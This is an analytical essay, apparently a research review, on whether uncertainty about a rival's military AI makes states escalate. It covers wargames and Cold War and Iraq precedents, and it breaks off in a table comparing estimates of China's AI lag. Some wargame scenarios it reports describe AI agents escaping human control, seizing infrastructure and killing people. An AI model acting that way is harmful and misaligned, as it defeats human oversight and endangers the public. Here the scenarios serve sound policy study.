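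The 28 players, all with military experience, formed seven teams of US military planners. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after the fictional country Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, with all four people on board killed. Lin-Greenberg assigned the players at random and kept everything else in the scenario the same.

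All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were the three that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg treats the sample as too small for statistical inference, so he also surveyed 158 US military officers. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

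The discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But both kinds of team spent most of their time on practical questions, such as how to prevent another attack and whether failing to respond would make the United States look weak.

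All seven teams knew what they had lost and who had destroyed it. They didn't know how Katunia would react to retaliation, but that was equally true whether they had lost a drone or a crew, so the experiment shows the effect of human losses rather than of uncertainty. A version about AI could leave half the teams unsure whether a Katunian officer or an automated air-defence system had fired the missile. That might calm players if their anger depends on someone having chosen to kill the crew, or it might make them retaliate harder if they thought the system could fire again at any moment.

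In a later book, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. These give leaders milder responses to choose from, but may also make it more tempting to begin escalating. Lin-Greenberg notes that leaders who expect little retaliation may be more willing to shoot down drones, and that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response.

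### A blockade that made no sense

Something similar happened in the game behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which a December 2020 article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes move by move. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and US allies all had many autonomous systems. China left many battlefield decisions to AI, while the United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge and sent machines into the most exposed positions.

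China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The US players were bewildered and could see no point in it. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew out of range.

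This is closer to the problem of a rival's AI, because the US players did not understand why the Chinese system had acted as it did. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article cites this lack of clarity as one cause of the escalation. But in its account, the US players' confusion about the blockade did not lead them to use force, and China took the next forceful step after the blockade had failed. If the confusion contributed, it may be because the US players did not see what China meant by a limited move, so China tried something harsher.

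The article also cites the low psychological barrier to attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft as a cause of escalation. This explanation fits Lin-Greenberg's warning better than his main result. His players lost one drone and did not retaliate, whereas the US and Japanese players lost a cargo ship and several aircraft during a continuing campaign and responded by killing a crew.

RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in danger, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in danger. According to the Sasakawa article, the drawback of the more cautious arrangement was that it left the United States and Japan reacting to China.

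Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. During an exercise near disputed islands, the United States and Japan let their ships' missile defences operate without human approval, but China only watched. RAND calls its report exploratory, and the game had no comparison group in which the US players knew how China's AI made decisions.

### Trusting people more than machines

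*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise about AI in nuclear command. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked players to advise a national leader during a crisis between four invented countries. The early rounds were about whether to adopt AI and how to respond when a rival did. Later rounds introduced data-merging and decision-support software, attacks on that software, and tools for choosing targets.

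Players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines. Some argued that leaders have learned how far to doubt human intelligence reports but have no such experience with algorithms. Others replied that people probably overestimate how accurate those reports are. Wehsener and colleagues didn't measure this difference in trust and suggest that others study it.

Most of this uncertainty was about the players' own AI. The players worried that its accuracy figures were incomplete and that an enemy had corrupted its data. They also worried that a rival's AI might be more biased than their own, or that the rival might have rushed it into service without proper testing. Helping a rival test its systems could reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, but players saw that it could also help the rival build better systems.

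Some players wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. Players also proposed telling the adversary that their own systems were still in development. That message might reassure a rival that no machine is close to making a launch decision, but it could also give the rival a motive for preventive attack. The reported findings include no decision to use more force because of uncertainty about an adversary's AI.

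The players' distrust is some evidence against the theory that leaders will become overconfident because they believe their software, but it is hard to say how far a real cabinet would share that distrust. AI researchers took part throughout and asked many of the technical questions, and Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without them. Some players were also willing to leave the systems running during the crisis to test them, though they were uncomfortable relying on the output. A minister who keeps seeing an estimate on a screen may find it hard to ignore.

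### From a cyber weakness to a rival's AI

The cyber game is the strongest of these experiments, but its players knew much more than a government usually knows about a rival's AI. Every team knew whether Other State had a way into its nuclear command, and the vulnerable teams also knew what an attack would do and that Other State expected it to work. A network vulnerability is a specific fault that one side can attack and the other can patch or work around, whereas a rival's general AI ability may show up as better targeting, faster repairs or nothing visible. If Arvia's cabinet knew that Belmar could cut its communications, it could give local commanders more authority. It is much less clear what the cabinet should do if it knows only that Belmar is good at AI.

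Schneider and colleagues also did not vary uncertainty by itself. The vulnerable teams were less sure of their nuclear forces than the others, but they were also in a worse position. A fifth group, told only that nobody knew whether Other State had access, could have separated the two effects. Without that group, the game shows how players react when they learn they are vulnerable but lack some details, not how they react when they don't know whether they are vulnerable.

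Even so, the results weaken the claim that fear of a hidden disadvantage will drive leaders to strike first with nuclear weapons. The vulnerable teams without an exploit didn't use nuclear weapons, even though they faced an invasion, an enemy that was considering nuclear use and a worst-case threat to their ability to retaliate. A vaguer worry about a rival's AI probably wouldn't have a much stronger effect, though it could if players imagined something worse than the cyber attack, such as AI that could find all their submarines, because waiting would then look more dangerous.

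These results provide almost no evidence for or against the main CSIS finding that the unknown group struck harder in the last round. In the second crisis of the cyber game, 85% of teams chose air attacks, but that figure does not measure how hard they attacked. The drone game varied human losses, and neither RAND nor the Institute for Security and Technology compared players who understood the rival's AI with players who did not.

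The cyber game suggests that closing the information gap can also be dangerous. Its most aggressive players were those who knew how to disable the rival's nuclear command. Among the teams that had a way into Other State's nuclear command, more than four in five used it after Other State invaded. These findings are compatible with the CSIS result, because knowing that a system exists is different from knowing how to disable it. But intelligence gathered to learn whether a system exists may also reveal how to disable it, as with the inspectors who would learn which of Belmar's links to jam.

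## Games about a rival's sudden AI breakthrough

In other games, a rival has made, or is about to make, an AI breakthrough big enough to decide the competition between two countries, which is a more alarming scenario than the one in the CSIS experiment. Players usually do not know how good the rival's system is, whether its advantage would last or how much time they have. Many of them recommend forceful steps. They may do so because they believe the rival's lead would be permanent and they will soon lose the chance to stop it, rather than because they are uncertain.

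By late 2025, RAND had run 52 of these games on a platform called Infinite Potential, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. Each game lasts two hours. In the usual format, ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared, then recommend a course of action to the president. In a second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they advise again. The organisers write both turns in advance, and nobody plays the rival.

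### A reported $200 billion programme

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario. It begins with a US intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

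Players could not check the central claim in either turn. China's deadline implied that AGI was a year away, which might have been a sound forecast or an official's wishful thinking. The company wanted help, so it had an obvious reason to call its model AGI. Players said they needed to judge whether such technical claims were true. They also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would bring a durable first-mover advantage, one that would last even after others caught up.

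The players had no such assessment, so they relied on their own beliefs. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players' views of this advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China harder to control.

Players also disagreed about whether to worry more about falling behind China or about AI's dangers to humanity. Those more worried about China wanted to hold back its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

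A "more aggressive response" in this game could fall short of an attack. Players often called for investment and looser energy rules, and suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. China might well respond to such measures by speeding up its own programme, which would accelerate the AI race but would not yet be a military escalation.

Much of the disagreement was about AGI rather than China. Players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. If AGI means software that can do the work of a competent office employee, a country that gets it in the spring may have gained little by the summer. If it means a system that rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, a few weeks could matter enormously. A spy in Beijing could find out whether the Chinese programme was on schedule, but not what AGI would do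 once it existed, because even the programme's own scientists would not know.

### A system that shuts American spies out

In Cyber Surprise, US intelligence learns that China has already built LING MAO, an AI system that automates software engineering, including finding and repairing faults in code. As LING MAO comes into service, it repairs the weaknesses that have long given the United States access to Chinese networks, and the United States begins to lose that access.

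Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove it is responsible. LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be taking advantage of the confusion.

RAND held six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, the players were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or exploit the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which could justify taking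 risks even if China might retaliate.

These players had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do. They also did not know how far comparable American models had progressed, which was just as important for judging China's lead. That lead might be a few weeks if an American laboratory had a similar system ready to use, or years if no American system came close. The government could have investigated American progress without spying.

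This scenario makes it hard to separate the effects of ignorance and time pressure, because each fault that LING MAO repairs takes away both a source of intelligence and a way to attack. A player who wants to act today may be frightened by how little the United States can see, or may want to use a weapon before it stops working. In Schneider and colleagues' cyber game, teams with a secret way into the enemy's network had a similar reason to hurry, but they had been told that the attack would probably work. The Cyber Surprise players, by contrast, were considering sabotage of a system they barely understood.

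LING MAO's first action is also defensive. A country that repairs its own software protects itself, but it also becomes harder for its rival to watch and attack, so the repairs can look threatening. This is an unusually pure case of the security dilemma. However, the game does not show how players would have responded to the repairs alone, because the scenario then adds an apparent attack on the American economy.

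The newsletter article uses only words such as "many" and "several" to indicate how many players favoured each option. It shows that sabotage had real support among experienced people, but not whether a majority would have approved it.

### When nobody knows who attacked

In a related game, Robot Insurgency, players face a more basic uncertainty, because in the first turn they do not know who has attacked them. The attack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

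*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in spring 2025. Its figures add up to 50 players, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 players.

Players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and would require an assertive response to stop China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China for help, so wrongly blaming China in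 the first turn could have alienated the country whose cooperation the players needed in the second.

Some players looked for steps that would make sense whoever had attacked. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. None of these steps requires force against another country. Not knowing whom to blame gave players a reason to choose defensive measures, at least at first.

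Uncertainty about what would happen next had the opposite effect. In all four runs players worried about further attacks, and they said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. This is the most direct evidence in any of these games that uncertainty makes players more inclined to use force. However, it is only the players' own account of their reasoning, and "more aggressive" may include drastic measures at home. Players in every run discussed, for example, whether the United States could shut down its own robots, vehicles and control systems on a large scale.

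Uncertainty about the attacker can also slow a government down. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI, including the jobs it has eliminated, and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide who was behind the events and how to respond in time to be useful. RAND treats this slowness as a weakness and recommends faster attribution. That is reasonable if the evidence really points to one culprit, but slowness may also keep a government from retaliating against the wrong country when early evidence is misleading.

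### Races between live teams

In Intelligence Rising, unlike in RAND's crisis exercises, people play the rivals. Teams represent governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, competing to develop "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what patterns they remembered.

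Secrecy and deception were common in the games, and theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets was one of the most frequent events. Even when teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other and often deceived each other. Companies told governments they cared about safety but often gave it low priority internally, so a government could misjudge its own country's AI as well as its rival's.

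Leaders who don't know what AI a rival has can try to steal the model, an option somewhere between restraint and attack. Theft reveals what the rival has and also closes part of the gap, which makes it more attractive than a patrol flight. But a rival that catches the intruder can't easily tell whether the aim was to copy the model or to sabotage it.

The races often ended with the world divided into American and Chinese blocs and the losing side using military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. A team that attacks because it is losing must know at least roughly where it stands, so its motive looks more like that of a preventive attack than fear of the unknown.

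The facilitators also remember that teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, so there were several winners. Some teams that feared permanent defeat may therefore have been closer to the leader than they thought, and better intelligence might have calmed them. The organisers could check this by comparing how far ahead each losing team believed its rival was with how far ahead it actually was, in the games that ended in military action.

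Memory is a weak basis for judging how often any of this happened, since a war is easier to remember than an uneventful game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that one purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and that running the games made them much more worried about a military conflict over AI. Their worry may be justified, but it isn't independent evidence that real races end this way, because the game's rules partly determine how a race ends.

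RAND has built two other games about competition between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one in which players act as national leaders trying to develop AGI and integrate it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The game covers how AGI affects relations between states generally, and escalation is only one part of that.

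Breakwater is much closer to the problem of a sudden lead. RAND designed the game to study when competitors in an AI race would resort to cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down, and how their beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect the risks they take. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) offers "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays, which is as much as a new exploratory game can produce. The game's questions are useful in themselves because they treat players' beliefs about the future of AI as a possible cause of attacks, separate from how much players know about the rival today.

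### Ignorance or belief in a lasting lead?

The games seem to favour belief as the explanation. In Two Moonshots, players with the same intelligence gave different advice depending on whether they expected a first-mover advantage. In Cyber Surprise, players who wanted sabotage feared a lasting loss of power, and in Intelligence Rising the losing side fought to stop the winner. Theory also supports this explanation. According to a RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage.

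But ignorance and belief can have a combined effect. Suppose Arvia hears a report that Belmar has made a breakthrough. Arvia would lose 0.1 for each year in which only Belmar has the new system. It could end the lead by sabotaging the system, but it would lose 0.3 from Belmar's retaliation. For simplicity, assume that sabotage always works and that Belmar retaliates even if the report was false.

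| Chance the cabinet gives to the breakthrough being real | Lead would last one year | Lead would last ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Hold back | Sabotage |
| 50% | Hold back | Sabotage |
| 20% | Hold back | Hold back |

If the lead would last only a year, Arvia can lose at most 0.1, so sabotage is never worthwhile and better intelligence would not change the decision. If the lead would last ten years, sabotage is worthwhile whenever the chance that the breakthrough is real exceeds 30%. Uncertainty can then make an attack more or less likely, depending on the cabinet's estimate of that chance. If the cabinet puts it at 50%, it attacks every time, but it would attack only half the time if it knew whether the breakthrough was real. If the cabinet puts it at 20%, it never attacks, but with that knowledge it would attack in one case out of five.

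The option to wait can also change the result. Suppose that the cabinet that sees a 50% chance of a real breakthrough could learn the truth by waiting a week, but might lose its access to Belmar's networks in the meantime. Sabotage today is worth 0.2 on average, because it has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 1 but brings a certain loss of 0.3. If the cabinet waits, it attacks only if the breakthrough is real and the access still exists, and then gains 0.7. Waiting is therefore worth 0.35 multiplied by the chance that the access survives, which makes it the better choice if that chance is above about 57%. The same uncertainty about the breakthrough can thus favor either waiting or striking, depending on how secure the cabinet's access is.

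This may help explain why sabotage appealed to so many players in Cyber Surprise, where LING MAO was already closing American access. In Two Moonshots, the Chinese programme still had a year to run, and many of the recommendations concerned money, energy and data. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Cyber Surprise players were also responding to attacks on their own country.

Besides improving its intelligence, a government can reduce its temptation to attack by limiting the harm a rival's lead would do. In the example, if Arvia could halve the harm from Belmar's lead to 0.05 a year, sabotage to prevent a ten-year lead would be worthwhile only if the chance of a real breakthrough were above 60%, instead of 30%. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make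 its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. They explicitly do not offer this as a plan for winning the race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly came to see agreements that protect the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical, because a government that expects to survive coming second has less reason to fight.

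### What a comparison group would add

All the players in a RAND crisis game lack the same information, so ignorance can't explain why they disagree with one another, but it could still have influenced all of them. If poor intelligence had made every player in Two Moonshots somewhat more willing to act against China, players who expected a first-mover advantage would still have been more aggressive than those who didn't, and by the same margin. To see the effect of ignorance, RAND would need other groups that faced the same Chinese programme with good intelligence about it.

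The effect of players' beliefs is also uncertain, because RAND did not assign them. A player who deeply distrusts the Chinese government may expect it to exploit AGI ruthlessly and may also favour tough measures for reasons unrelated to AI. Or a player who has already decided on a tough response may cite first-mover advantage because it is the most persuasive argument available. The organisers could reduce this second problem by asking each player privately, before the crisis begins, how long a lead in AGI would last. They could then check whether the answers predict what players recommend.

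Random assignment would deal with both problems. The organisers could write four versions of Two Moonshots. Half of the players would receive detailed, reliable intelligence about the Chinese programme, while the other half would learn only that it exists. Within each half, some players would read that experts expect any lead to disappear within months, and the others would read that experts expect it to last for decades.

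If players chose their responses individually, 128 of them would be enough to detect a moderate effect of either ignorance or belief, because each comparison would use every player. To test whether ignorance matters more when players expect a lasting lead, the organisers would have to compare two differences. Detecting a gap of the same size between them would require about four times as many players, or 512.

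RAND's series is already on this scale. At two hours a game, 1,400 player hours amount to about 700 seats, or 13 to 14 players per game. If the correlation between people in the same room is the same as in the earlier calculation for CSIS, they would provide about as much statistical information as 310 people deciding alone. That would have been enough for the simpler comparisons if RAND had used every game for one scenario with four briefings.

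RAND ran these games for a different purpose, which Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness". The organisers look for the capabilities and plans that players wish they had. RAND has since compiled observations from 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026 on five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, again to identify what people would need in such a crisis. Many scenarios and varied groups suit this purpose. So does improving a scenario between runs, as Smith and colleagues did with Robot Insurgency, although this makes the runs harder to compare. Smith and colleagues say that RAND will look for trends once it has run a scenario often enough. Such trends could show that players reliably favour sabotage in Cyber Surprise, but not whether they do so because they lack information or because they fear a permanent defeat.

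### How a scenario can invite strong action

A game about a breakthrough also starts with an unusual piece of news. The National Security Advisor has called an emergency meeting, an expert has described an alarming development, and the players have two hours to recommend something to the president. A player who suggests waiting may feel that they are not taking part. When the situation worsens in the second turn, caution in the first can look like a mistake, even though the organisers wrote the second turn before the game began.

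The options players are given can have a similar effect. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the US government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems and military action against states that may be involved. Players are free to reject these ideas, but they didn't have to think of them. If staff papers offer four forceful options and one cautious one, a group may recommend force partly because of that imbalance.

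The briefing may also make a breakthrough seem more certain than it would in a real crisis. In Cyber Surprise, US intelligence knows that LING MAO exists and what it is called. A real government might notice only that it was losing access to Chinese networks, and might reasonably suspect a software update or a careless spy. Governments also hear about foreign breakthroughs that turn out to be exaggerated. A player who always recommends sabotage would seem to have good judgment in a game where the breakthrough is real. But if only one alarming report in ten were true, a real official who did the same would be wrong nine times out of ten.

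Organisers of Two Moonshots could test the effect of time pressure by telling some groups that China plans to achieve AGI in 12 months and others that it plans to do so in ten years, while keeping the budget and options the same. If both sets of groups recommended equally aggressive steps, the drama of the announcement or the list of options would explain those steps better than time pressure.

A designer's expectations can also shape a scenario. Wargamers writing in War on the Rocks ran a border dispute with AI players and expected escalation, because earlier research had found it. The players escalated only after the wargamers had changed the scenario twice. Trying one change after another is a sensible way to look for a cause, and they reported the peaceful versions along with the violent one. If they had published only the last version, the crisis itself would have seemed to lead to nuclear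 war.

Players in Cyber Surprise can also recommend sabotaging LING MAO without facing a response, because nobody plays the Chinese government. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise CSIS ran in July 2026 that did include a Chinese side. A bipartisan group of members of two House committees played Washington in a cyber crisis set in 2027, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The agent is no substitute for Chinese leaders, and a single exercise has no comparison group. But organisers could run the same agent against many groups and give only some of them good intelligence about its capabilities. Players who chose sabotage would then have to deal with the agent's response.

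## How governments have acted on gaps in what they knew

No military crisis is publicly known to have turned on uncertainty about a rival's AI. Even hypothetical ones are thin. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, complains in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could trigger or prolong a war. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

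Governments have often known just as little about a rival's other weapons, and in three cases researchers have since studied what both sides believed. In the late 1950s, the United States did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In 1983, Soviet leaders did not know whether NATO was about to attack, and in 2003, the United States did not know whether Iraq still had banned weapons.

### The missile gap

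In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket built to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American leaders did not know how many of these missiles it would build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the worst guesses by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Many politicians, including Senator John F. Kennedy, took this estimate of capacity as a forecast and warned of a "missile gap".

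The CIA could check with its high-flying U-2 spy plane. But President Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union after a Soviet protest in March 1958 and allowed no more until July 1959, according to *The CIA and the U-2 Program* (1998), the agency's official history by Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach. He had said that nothing would make him ask for a declaration of war faster than Soviet aircraft violating American airspace. So for 16 months, while politicians argued about the gap, he went without his best source of evidence because he feared how the Soviets would react to the flights. The policy teams in CSIS's "On the Radar" games were cautious for the same reason.

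The resumed flights found no large missile force, but each photographed only a narrow strip of an enormous country. On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers set out to cross the Soviet Union from south to north, partly to photograph a suspected missile site at Plesetsk. A Soviet missile brought him down on the way. Washington claimed he had been on a weather flight, and Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured him alive. At a summit in Paris two weeks after the flight, Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed.

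Satellites settled the question without another plane being shot down. In August 1960 the first successful Corona mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. In June 1961 US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. By September they had cut this to between 10 and 25, in an estimate the CIA later published in *Corona: America's First Satellite Program* (Ruffner, 1995). US Air Force intelligence dissented and kept its figure at about 50. Historians now think the true number was about four.

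Kennedy, by then president, sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in March 1961, partly because the United States did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had. He did not reverse course when the revised estimate arrived six months later. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles in submarines. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), attributes these totals largely to bargaining between the White House, the Air Force and Congress.

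The correction may have created a new danger. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly announced that American nuclear forces were far superior. Khrushchev's bluff had failed, and a year later he put missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he did this to make up for the weakness Gilpatric had exposed. If Arvia learned that Belmar's AI was weak, Belmar would likewise have a strong reason to look for some other advantage.

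In this case the American government feared it was behind and bought weapons, but did not attack. Eisenhower and Kennedy could wait because American bombers could have devastated the Soviet Union however many missiles it had.

### The Soviet war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared an American nuclear attack. The United States was rearming and was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners feared these missiles could hit their command centres within minutes. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, launched an intelligence programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Benjamin Fischer describes the programme in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a study published by the CIA. Soviet officers abroad watched for signs that a Western government was preparing for war, such as lights burning late in defence ministries or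 unusual drives for blood donors.

The programme had a built-in bias towards alarm. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues did not believe war was coming but reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as a reason to ask for more.

RYaN also included a KGB computer model. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (a panel of outside advisers), says the model compared Soviet with American strength using some 40,000 weighted pieces of data. It set American power at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously weak at 40, and by 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. The score was less precise than it looked, because it depended on weights that somebody had to choose and on facts that frightened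 or obedient officers had supplied.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response. The exercise ended on schedule, and the Soviet units ended their alert.

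Perroots didn't know how afraid some Soviet officials may have been. The advisory board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", since he had acted on instinct. With better information, he might have asked NATO to cut the exercise short, or he might have decided that a frightened enemy was about to strike and recommended an alert of his own.

Those who have studied the episode disagree about how close it came to war. In May 1984 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The advisory board thought this far too confident and said the United States might unknowingly have put relations on a hair trigger. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses Soviet bloc records to argue that the bloc's intelligence services recognised Able Archer as an exercise, that RYaN was still far from complete in 1983, and that nobody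 in Moscow was preparing to fight. Miles's case seems stronger on whether war was imminent, because a frightened leadership should have left more traces in its allies' files than he found. But the most important Soviet military and KGB records are still closed, and the air units did go on alert.

On 18 November 1983, shortly after the Able Archer exercise, President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. In January 1984 he gave a notably conciliatory speech. His advisers had been working on a softer line before the exercise, so the scare was not the only reason for the change.

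When Arvia guesses at how good Belmar's AI is, it is in the same position as the Americans during the missile gap. In 1983, by contrast, Soviet officials could count NATO's missiles fairly well but did not know what NATO intended by moving them, and NATO did not know how the people running the Soviet warning system would interpret an exercise. Two governments can frighten each other in this way even when each has a rough idea of the other's strength.

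### Iraq before 2003

Iraq is the only case here in which ignorance of this kind contributed to a war. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than Western intelligence agencies had believed, and analysts resolved not to underestimate Iraq again. The inspectors left in December 1998. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and probably held 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents.

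Iraq had no such stockpile. Charles Duelfer, who led the CIA's search for the weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, which required him to show that the weapons were gone. He also wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, to suspect that he still had some. Duelfer concluded that he tried to do both. The United States could also see the ambiguity he intended for Iran.

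Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro apply a version of the preventive-attack argument to the 2003 Iraq War in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, a state can secretly start building a powerful weapon, and its rival sees only unreliable signs of whether it has, so the rival sometimes attacks a state that was building nothing. American leaders expected to defeat Iraq quickly and thought an Iraqi nuclear weapon would do great harm to their country, so a preventive attack looked worthwhile. Some also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, and after the attacks of September 2001 leaders were less willing to run risks.

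Better information arrived before the invasion of Iraq. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites without finding a stockpile or a revived nuclear programme. The United States still invaded in March 2003.

A calculation shows how a leader could rationally ignore so many clean inspections. Suppose he starts 95% sure that the weapons exist. If he thinks inspectors would find hidden weapons four times out of five, a clean report should reduce his confidence to about 79%. If he thinks Iraq hides things so well that inspectors would succeed only one time in five, his confidence should fall only to about 94%. Under that second assumption, it is almost impossible for inspections to reassure him. A government looking for a rival's hidden AI could easily end up in the same position, since a model is much easier to hide than a nerve gas factory.

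Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer doubts that the ambiguity was a deliberate strategy. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) she argues from Iraqi records that the leadership mostly tried to comply after 1991, but feared that admitting its earlier lies would bring more punishment and no relief from sanctions. Officials had also destroyed weapons and paperwork without keeping proof, and some kept hiding things from the inspectors on their own initiative. If she is right, Iraq is a poor example of deterrence by ambiguity and a more worrying precedent for AI. Belmar could sincerely want to show that its software does not control the missile batteries and still look guilty, because it once lied about the software or because its officers kept no record of how they had set it up.

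### How far behind is China?

Uncertainty about the rival is already part of the AI competition between the United States and China, though so far it has affected trade policy more than military decisions. American estimates of how far China lags range from a few months to many years, partly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score and uses it to estimate how long Chinese models take to match American ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can finish by itself. Stanford University's AI Index compares models by the votes of users who choose the better of two anonymous answers. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave their own judgments. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,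 Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that Bessent was talking about chips.

| Source | Date | What it compares | China's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Combined benchmark scores since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
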